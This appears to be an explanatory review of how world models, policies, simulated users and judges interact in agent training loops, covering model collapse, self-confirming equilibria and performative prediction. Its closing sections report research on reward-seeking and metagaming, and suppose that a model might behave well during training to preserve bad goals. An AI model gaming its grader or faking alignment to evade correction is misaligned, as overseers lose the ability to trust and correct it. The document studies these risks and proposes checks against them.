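In one example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert will correctly predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model then has to pick a box itself, it picks at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

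The delusion can persist over many choices. In another test, Ortega and colleagues used five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A simulated expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model then imitated the expert for 20 rounds without being told which machine was best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs when it treated its own past actions as evidence of which machine was best, but came to favour the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions.

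Three runs are few, but the probabilities explain the result. Choosing a machine multiplies the model's odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss on that machine divides those odds by only 3, so choosing a machine and losing still doubles them.

Self-delusion hardly matters if the observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. Otherwise, no number of recorded demonstrations can remove the delusion without assumptions about what the expert knew. One solution is to let the model choose for itself while an expert who knows the hidden fact gives the right choice at each step. The two formulas for the car also fit the boxes, with the location of the prize in place of the hazard. Ortega and colleagues nevertheless call their problem unrelated to observational confounding, the usual name for errors like the one in the driving log.

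A policy can make a similar mistake when it imitates logged actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a driver whose dashboard light comes on during braking. The light reliably predicts whether the driver will be braking a moment later, so an imitator may learn to brake because the light is on.

### Choosing the other side's moves

A model that generates both actions and outcomes also makes it easy to choose an outcome as if it were an action. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One earns 10 or −10 and the other earns 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. A search for the best imagined trajectory will pick the first action because it can earn 10, even though it averages 0 and the second averages 5.

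Villaflor and colleagues then tested a simulated car following another that brakes hard half the time. A sequence model called Decision Transformer, prompted to achieve the highest return in its training data, crashed every time the car in front braked. Villaflor and colleagues instead trained separate models of the policy and the world, and chose the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome was best. This agent never crashed, and its average return was 78.5, compared with 28.5 for Decision Transformer.

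The comparison changes two things, because the new agent also plans for the worst case. A separate world model is also not the only solution. On a harder driving benchmark, the same method completed 96.3% of routes, while a method with no world model completed 99.0%.

A world model can make the opposite mistake and change the agent's action. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 recorded scenes that ended in a crash. Each model received the camera image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a crash in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the other scenes, the models most often avoided the crash by making the imagined car leave the path it had been given, for example by slowing or stopping.

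The paper attributes this to survivorship bias, because dangerous moments in ordinary driving logs nearly always end safely. A model trained on both accident videos and ordinary driving generated a crash in 86% of the scenes. It also generated false crashes in 8% of accident-free clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. The test scenes resembled its training videos, which may have helped it.

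A second test avoided this advantage by using a research van and a pedestrian dummy. The world models helped choose whether to brake or drive on. Once the dummy began to enter the van's path, Vista led to the right choice 30% of the time and the new model did so every time, though there were only six trials. *CausalDrive* (2026) similarly adds uncommon manoeuvres, such as aggressive steering, to its training data so that the world model will follow them.

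### Recovering a world model from a policy

A policy can also contain a world model that nobody set out to train. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have one.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

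√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For example, the robot could succeed either by lifting a wet mug at most k times in 100 attempts or by lifting it more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. If a lift works nine times in ten, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 95. The value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the probability that a lift works. The method uses only the policy's choices, so nobody has to look inside the network.

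For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 11 and 0.045 when n is 101. For rare events, this limit can be large relative to the probability. If P is 0.001, the limit at n = 101 is 0.0047, almost five times P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence and still have a poor model of rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work, so one can't work out the probabilities even from a perfect policy.

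In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered world model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

One objection is that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan or that any part of the network works as a simulator. A giant lookup table from goals to actions would also satisfy the theorem. The competence requirement is demanding too, and a robot that can only put mugs on shelves doesn't meet it. The theorem also assumes full observation, a restriction that the follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

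The term "world model" becomes much less useful if researchers apply it to every such policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists this broad usage among the reasons the term is ambiguous. But the theorem does more than give us a way to describe policies, because it establishes what an agent must learn to become competent.

The method Richens and colleagues use to recover a world model from an agent's policy doesn't remove the need for real data. They note that if an agent is competent only by the standards of its own world model, the method recovers that model. Applied to a policy trained in a faulty simulation, it could reveal that the policy relies on boxes jumping into the robot's hand, but not how real boxes behave.

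### One language model in both roles

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, use a single language model as both the agent and part of its environment. As the agent, it takes an action and then predicts the next few states. The algorithm compares these predictions with the actual states and increases the reward for actions whose consequences the model predicted well:

R = R_task · (1 + R_prediction)

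Because the two terms are multiplied, a failed attempt earns nothing for good predictions.

When it acts as the environment, the same model reads the agent's failed attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and finds earlier tasks with similar failures for the agent to practise. In one example, the agent had to put a clean bar of soap on a toilet-paper holder but didn't wash the soap first. The model retrieved tasks that involved a clean cloth and a clean sponge.

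The table shows success rates in percent for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Role-Agent builds on GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| Role-Agent without task selection | 87.5 | 66.9 |
| Role-Agent without the prediction reward | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Role-Agent | 90.9 | 71.9 |

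Both parts help, and the gains over GiGPO are large compared with the roughly one-point variation between training runs. Most of the improvement over GRPO comes from GiGPO, though. Success in ALFWorld fell to 75.6% when the model had to predict ten steps ahead instead of two or three. Wang and colleagues suggest that long predictions crowd the model's context and encourage guesswork and reward hacking.

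Wang and colleagues describe the model as both agent and environment, but ALFWorld and WebShop still supply every state and reward. If the agent wrongly expects a shop to sell a red kettle, the actual page shows that it doesn't. If the same network also generated the page, it might well include the kettle, and the agent would never discover the mistake.

Role-Agent's diagnoses have no such check. If the model left the soap unwashed because it hadn't learned that washing was required, its diagnosis may miss that mistake too. Wang and colleagues report that a stronger, separate model can improve the diagnoses, which is consistent with this concern, but using one would also bring in outside knowledge.

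Sharing weights also has advantages, as it did for Dreamer 4's imitation agent, which shared the world model's network. And separate networks can make the same mistakes if they learn from the same data. Systems without any outside check are riskier. Li and colleagues describe one called Simia, in which a language model plays the user, the agent and the environment. It generated more than 90,000 transitions from a handful of examples, without access to a real environment.

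### Opponents and simulated users

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or earlier versions of itself. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the agent providing its own environment. From one player's point of view, the opponent's policy π_opp is part of the transition model:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_opp(b | s) · p(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the opponent's action. The rules of the game, p(s′ | s, a, b), stay the same, but the left-hand side changes whenever the opponent learns.

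Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. A world model trained on these games will predict that paper wins 60% of the time. If the opponent then switches to scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, paper will win only 20% of the time. A model that takes both players' moves as input would still predict the winner correctly, and only its estimate of how often the opponent plays each move would need updating.

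Treating the opponent as an unknown part of the environment can therefore make an agent play worse. Villaflor and colleagues cite an experiment in which a version of MuZero did this in chess and played catastrophically worse than the ordinary two-player version. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game StarCraft II, trained against a league of opponents. According to Zong and colleagues, some specialised in exploiting its weaknesses, and others were past versions that kept it from forgetting how to beat them.

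People can be part of an agent's environment too. A customer-service agent's next observation is the customer's reply, so a text world model can stand in for the customer. Li and colleagues describe a project that swapped the roles in 384,000 existing conversations to train a model to produce the user's side. Zong and colleagues describe SEAD, in which the simulated users become harder to deal with as the agent improves. An agent trained with simulated users learns what works on them, so it may never learn to be brief if they are more patient than actual customers.

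### Outcomes that no relabelling can change

Some disputes about the boundary have no practical consequences. Zong and colleagues count a language model that writes tasks as part of the environment, because it doesn't compete or cooperate with the agent within the task. Calling GenEnv's task generator a second agent instead wouldn't change how the generator's weights are updated.

The distinction between agent and environment matters for learning because training can change some outcomes directly and others only through the agent's actions. A robot can get a mug onto a real shelf only by moving it there. Changing the weights of its policy, its world model or both won't move the mug by itself. Even in Yang's proposal, real tests still determine whether the agent has improved.

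In chess self-play, neither player can change the rules, which determine who has won. Self-play is therefore not a counterexample, even though both players can share the same weights.

Customers are a harder case because no fixed rules determine their replies. An agent can influence a real customer, but it can't decide what the customer will say. But if a simulated customer shares the agent's weights, training the agent also changes the customer. The simulated customer could become easier to please with every update, and the agent's scores would then rise even if it had learned nothing about serving people.

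## What can go wrong over many rounds

One update may make a simulated customer only slightly easier to please, but after fifty updates the agent could be practising on a customer who accepts anything. Model exploitation can happen within one round, when a policy finds errors in the world model, and fresh real data can then correct those errors. Other failures appear only over many rounds, and some persist no matter how much new data the agent collects.

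### Routes that the robot never retries

Suppose a robot can carry mugs to an office through a hallway or across a courtyard. The true success rate is 60% for the hallway and 90% for the courtyard. The first log contains 20 hallway trips, of which 16 succeeded, and two courtyard trips, of which one succeeded. A world model fitted to this log estimates these rates at 80% and 50%.

In each round, the robot makes 20 trips by the route with the higher estimate, and the engineers refit the world model to the whole log. For the table, we assume that exactly 12 of every 20 hallway trips succeed.

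| | Route taken | Estimate for the hallway | Estimate for the courtyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80% | 50% |
| Round 1 | Hallway | 70% | 50% |
| Round 2 | Hallway | 67% | 50% |
| Round 3 | Hallway | 65% | 50% |

The world model overrated the hallway, so the robot went there, and its failures corrected the estimate. But the model also underrated the courtyard by 40 percentage points, and that error hasn't shrunk after three rounds because the robot never goes there. More rounds won't help, since the hallway estimate will settle near 60%, still above the model's 50% estimate for the courtyard. The robot will keep delivering 12 mugs a round when it could deliver 18.

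The robot doesn't need much bad luck to get into this position, since a route that works 90% of the time fails exactly once in two trips 18% of the time. It keeps taking the hallway because the hallway's success rate, though mediocre, is still higher than the false estimate for the courtyard. If only 8 of every 20 hallway trips had succeeded, the hallway estimate would have dropped to 48% after four rounds, and the robot would have tried the courtyard again.

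Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine consider players who each do the best they can given their beliefs and never observe anything that contradicts them. Their beliefs must be right about what happens in the game, but can be wrong about what would follow from moves that nobody makes. The robot is in a one-player version. Its world model would score almost perfectly on fresh data from its own trips.

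This risk has been observed in Sutton's maze agent, which never found the new shortcut, but its world was small enough to store in a table. In loops with large video models, the risk has been argued for but not yet observed. WorldGym and the Veo simulator both underrated familiar policies, which does no harm as long as the policies' ranking stays the same. The search for exploits on the humanoid couldn't have uncovered behaviour that the model underrates either, because training in a world model brings out behaviour that the model overrates.

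The remedy is to try neglected actions occasionally. Ten extra courtyard trips would probably yield nine successes and raise the estimate to 83%. If the courtyard had really been a 50% route, the same ten trips would have meant about one fewer successful delivery. Sutton's bonus for long-untried actions encourages such trips, and Ross and Bagnell's exploration data also provide them if the data include the courtyard.

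A penalty on uncertain predictions has the opposite effect. It makes sense when the world model is frozen, but a robot that also collects its data under the penalty has even less reason to enter the courtyard. Engineers can avoid this conflict by training two policies, one that avoids uncertainty for deliveries and one that seeks it out, like Plan2Explore's, for gathering data.

### Retraining on data that the policy has changed

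Unlike the hallway robot's loop, a loop may also fail to settle, because each new world model changes the policy, which then produces different data for the next world model.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining in rounds then follows the rule

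θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ_t)

Three quantities determine whether this converges. The sensitivity ε says how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit, measured as the average distance by which one would have to shift the probability. The smoothness β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change with the data or the parameters. The convexity m is the least curvature of the loss, so a large m means that the best parameters are sharply defined. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every round multiplies the distance to a stable point by at most εβ/m. Retraining therefore converges if

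ε < m/β

Suppose a world model has one parameter θ, the predicted chance that a mug slips. The policy squeezes harder when the model predicts more slips, but the log doesn't record how hard the robot squeezed. The actual slip rate is 0.5 − bθ, where b measures how strongly the policy reacts. With squared error as the loss, β and m are equal and the sensitivity is b, so the condition is b < 1. The table shows the prediction over five rounds, each using only the latest data.

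| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.338 | 0.295 |

With b = 0.5, the prediction approaches one third. With b = 1.2, its swings grow until, from round 12 on, it alternates between 0 and 0.5. When the world model predicts no slips, the policy grips too loosely and drops half the mugs. The next model then predicts that half will slip, and the policy squeezes so hard that none fall.

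Keeping old data damps the swings. If engineers fit the model to data from all rounds so far, weighting each round equally, the predictions for b = 1.2 run 0.200, 0.230, 0.228, 0.228 and settle near 0.227. This is another reason to add to the dataset instead of replacing it, as Ross and Bagnell do.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. At b = 0.5, the stable prediction of one third is exactly right, because a third of the mugs do slip. A prediction of 0.375 would be wrong, since the slip rate would then be about 0.31. Its average squared error would still be slightly lower, because a harder squeeze makes the outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call the prediction with the lowest such error performatively optimal, and they prove that it lies close to the stable one when the data change only weakly in response to predictions. Neither prediction minimises the number of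 broken mugs, because the loss measures only prediction error. The hallway example is also a stable point, where the model is accurate but the route is bad.

A world model of a kitchen, though, can avoid this feedback in a way that traffic forecasts can't. If the log records how hard the agent squeezes, the model can learn the slip rate for each level of force. Those rates don't depend on the policy, so a new policy changes only how often each level occurs. The feedback can still cause trouble if the model is too simple to fit all the levels at once, or if data on some of them are missing. It is harder to fix where the environment itself reacts, as customers, opponents and other drivers do.

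Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) deal with that case in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities can depend on the policy in use. A policy is stable if it is the best one in the environment that arises in response to it. Ordinary optimisation can jump between policies, because a tiny change in the rewards can make the courtyard better than the hallway and send every trip there. Their method therefore maximises

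Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

where d(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes action a in state s. The second term makes it costly to concentrate on a few actions, so a small change in the environment produces only a small change in the policy. With a large enough λ, repeated retraining converges. The more strongly the environment reacts, the larger λ has to be, and the further the stable policy may end up from the one that collects the most reward.

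These results are theorems with simple illustrations, and the oscillation hasn't been a prominent problem in actual world-model loops. According to Li and colleagues, DynaWeb shows that a web agent and its world model can train together stably, although they still list keeping both stable among the difficulties of co-evolution. They also say long-term adaptation to changing websites is unexplored.

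There is better evidence that loops level off. Zong and colleagues compared results across many papers on co-evolution and found that the gains shrink as systems approach a plateau. This could mean that the agent has nearly mastered the task or that it is stuck in a small part of the environment. One way to tell is to restart the loop from different initial data and see whether it reaches the same plateau.

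### World models trained on generated data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a chain of generative models, each on the output of the one before. They call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare events disappear early, and later the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

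Rare events can disappear from a chain of world models through sampling alone. Suppose a wet handle slips once in 100 grasps, and each world model generates 100 grasps to train its successor. The first batch has a 37% chance of containing no slips. A successor that matches those frequencies will never generate one, so no later model can relearn it. By the fifth generation, the chance that slips have vanished is about 73%. The average slip rate over many such chains stays at 1%, because the chains that still have slips tend to have too many of them.

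In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. A passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. Keeping a random tenth of the original data in every round made the decline much milder.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) built on that last finding in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They argue that replacing all earlier data with new output is unrealistic, because people usually add generated data to what they already have. For linear regression, they calculated what happens when each generation produces as much data as there was at the start. If the new data replace the old, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations n. If the data accumulate, the first model's error is multiplied only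 by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Experiments with language models, image models and a diffusion model of molecules showed the same contrast.

In the wet-handle example, real data keep the slips from disappearing for good. If a tenth of each training set is real and the sets are large, a world model that has stopped producing slips will produce them at more than half the true rate within seven generations.

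*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this reassurance by showing that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. If a fifth of the grasps always come from a generator that never shows slips, the estimated slip rate will approach 0.8% instead of 1%, however many grasps there are. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) responds to the more alarming predictions about model collapse. It counts eight definitions of the term in the literature and argues that several of the worst scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions and are easy to avoid.

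Research on world models also uses the term "model collapse" inconsistently. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* uses it for damage from fine-tuning on the exact wording of observations. Those observations come from the real environment, so this is a different problem from collapse caused by training on model-generated data.

Collapse in Shumailov's sense can occur only if the world model trains on generated data, which it doesn't in most of the loops researchers have built. In DreamerV3, VLAW and WoVR, imagined rollouts train the policy, while the world model learns from what happened in the game, on the robot or in the benchmark. An error in an imagined rollout, such as a mug that floats to the shelf, may mislead the policy, but it never becomes training data for the next world model.

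Other designs are more exposed to collapse. DreamGym's experience model draws on its own earlier output, though this doesn't retrain its weights. Genie would be at risk if its makers trained it on recordings from its own worlds. A world model that starts from a video generator is also at risk if the internet video used to train the generator includes a growing share of generated clips. None of these cases has produced a measured collapse of a world model over many rounds, so the evidence comes from text and image models.

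The obvious protection is to keep the real log and add to it, labeling which transitions are generated. Another approach is to tie the generated data to something outside the model. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe SPICE, in which one language model alternates between two roles. As the challenger, it reads a document and writes questions about it. As the reasoner, it must answer them without seeing the document. According to the survey, grounding the questions in documents keeps hallucinations from amplifying.

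A policy's behaviour can become less varied even when the training data are real transitions. If a policy keeps imitating its own successful rollouts, it may settle on one way of grasping a mug. Its log will still be accurate but will cover less and less, so the world model will gradually get worse at predicting other grasps. Zong and colleagues list this loss of diversity among the ways co-evolving systems can fail.

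### One judge for training and testing

Filtering generated data with a verifier can also prevent collapse, but the outcome then depends on the verifier. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a linear model of this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their model, filtering improves the generator at first, but over many rounds the estimates drift towards the values built into the verifier. The gains therefore level off or reverse unless those values are correct.

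Suppose a robot makes 100 imagined attempts. It puts the mug on the shelf in 50, holds it just in front of the shelf in 10 and drops it in 40. The judge mistakes the 10 near misses for successes. If the policy learns to imitate the 60 accepted attempts in the same proportions, it will put the mug on the shelf 83% of the time and hold it in front of the shelf 17% of the time.

The policy has really improved, by 33 percentage points. But the judge now accepts every attempt, so further rounds filter nothing out and the remaining mistake is permanent. If the researchers use the same judge for their final test, they will report a success rate of 100%. With reinforcement learning the outcome could be worse, because near misses earn full reward and may be easier to produce.

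A second judge that learned from similar data might also confuse the two positions and miss the error. A person looking at the shelf or a sensor under the mug would detect it immediately.

The conditions for this failure already exist in world-model loops. VLAW's judge was too lenient at first, which the researchers discovered because people had labelled the attempts. In Genie 3, the same kind of judge scored SIMA 2 in both training and testing. But no study has measured how much a shared mistake grows over many rounds of such a loop.

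The best evidence of harm comes from simulated users. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents' success fell sharply when researchers replaced their simulated user, GPT-4o prompted to act as one, with a model trained on real conversations. Another study compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks and found that many simulators made the tasks too easy by being overly polite and forgiving. A third found that simulators imitate people of some demographics and dialects less faithfully than others. An agent could therefore improve with every round on its simulated users while getting no better at serving people whose way of speaking the simulator doesn't capture.

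Li and colleagues warn more generally that gains in this field may reflect agreement with the evaluator instead of better service to real users. But training with simulated users can transfer to real ones. UserRL, a system in their survey, trained an agent this way, and tests with real people confirmed its advantage.

When the judge learns along with the agent, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. A rise from 60% to 80% could come from a better policy or from a more lenient judge. Zong and colleagues recommend evaluators that take no part in training, tests that remove one component at a time, and matches between current and earlier versions. In a world-model loop, researchers could run the new policy in an old world model and have the new judge rescore old attempts. If the old attempts now score higher, the judge has changed. These checks can detect drift but not a mistake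 that every version shares, so someone still has to check the results in the real world.

### Traits that spread alongside the reward

Even with an accurate judge, training can make a behaviour more common that nobody intended to reward. Let z be 1 if an attempt shows some trait, such as squeezing the handle hard, and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt. The change in the trait's average frequency is then

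Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Suppose an update makes half of a robot's attempts 1.2 times as likely, because they earned more reward, and the other half 0.8 times as likely. If 40% of the better attempts and 20% of the worse ones involve a hard squeeze, the share of attempts with a hard squeeze rises from 30% to 32%, even if squeezing contributed nothing to the success. This change follows a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

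*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a small policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Its frequency couldn't change if no available action displayed it. A change of two percentage points is easy to miss in one round, but selection can repeat it for as long as the correlation lasts.

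Safety researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that instead of the intended task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

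Suppose, as a simplification, that each update doubles the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment. Each local trick works in only one environment, while reward-seeking works in all of them but starts out a thousand times rarer than any trick. After 20 updates in a single environment, reward-seeking and that environment's trick have both doubled 20 times, so reward-seeking is still a thousand times rarer. If the 20 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick doubles only twice while reward-seeking doubles 20 times, which makes it about 260 times as common as any one trick. *Physics of RL* used an earlier toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

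The prediction matters for generated worlds because their main attraction is variety. An agent that practises in a thousand generated kitchens may learn to find the shelf in any of them, but it may also learn to get high scores from the one judge used in all of them. Varying the kitchens doesn't distinguish between these outcomes as long as the judge rewards both.

Experiments on language models have given mixed results on how common reward-seeking is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions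 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, and the details of the training evidently matter.

A model may also reason about the training process. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally did this unprompted, in ordinary behavioural tests that didn't mention training or future models. In some of its reasoning, GLM-5.3 considered that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and it took this into account when choosing what to do.

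In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals unchanged, and pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", or reasoning about how one is being tested and scored. OpenAI has also observed elaborate metagaming in a model by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. It was sometimes hard to tell from the reasoning whether the model thought it was being tested or trained.

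Neither van der Weij and colleagues nor Højmark and Newman studied a loop with a world model, so the case for this risk in such loops is still theoretical. An agent's log trains the next policy and also determines which situations the next world model covers, so an agent that reasoned about its own training could influence both by choosing where to go. A language model acting as a web agent might be able to reason this way, though a small network that steers a gripper could not.

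Traits can also pass from one generation to the next without any such reasoning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a language model prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A second copy of the same original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect generally failed when the two models did not start from the same original. WebEvolver's agent and world model began as copies of the same Llama model, and the agent learned from trajectories that the world model had helped to generate. Nobody has tested whether a trait could pass to the agent through those trajectories.

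Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues more generally that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If so, both good and bad traits could last. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. The improvements extended to areas outside the training and held up under adversarial pressure.

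In a world-model loop, developers can measure traits after every round, using tests whose results never enter the training data. Højmark and Newman recommend searching the training attempts for reasoning about training, because developers can't tell from the finished model alone when a habit began. Zong and colleagues add that developers should be able to return to an earlier, verified version. In a loop, that means restoring the policy, the world model and the judge together, and removing the log entries that the unwanted policy produced. Otherwise, the next round could teach the restored policy the same habit.
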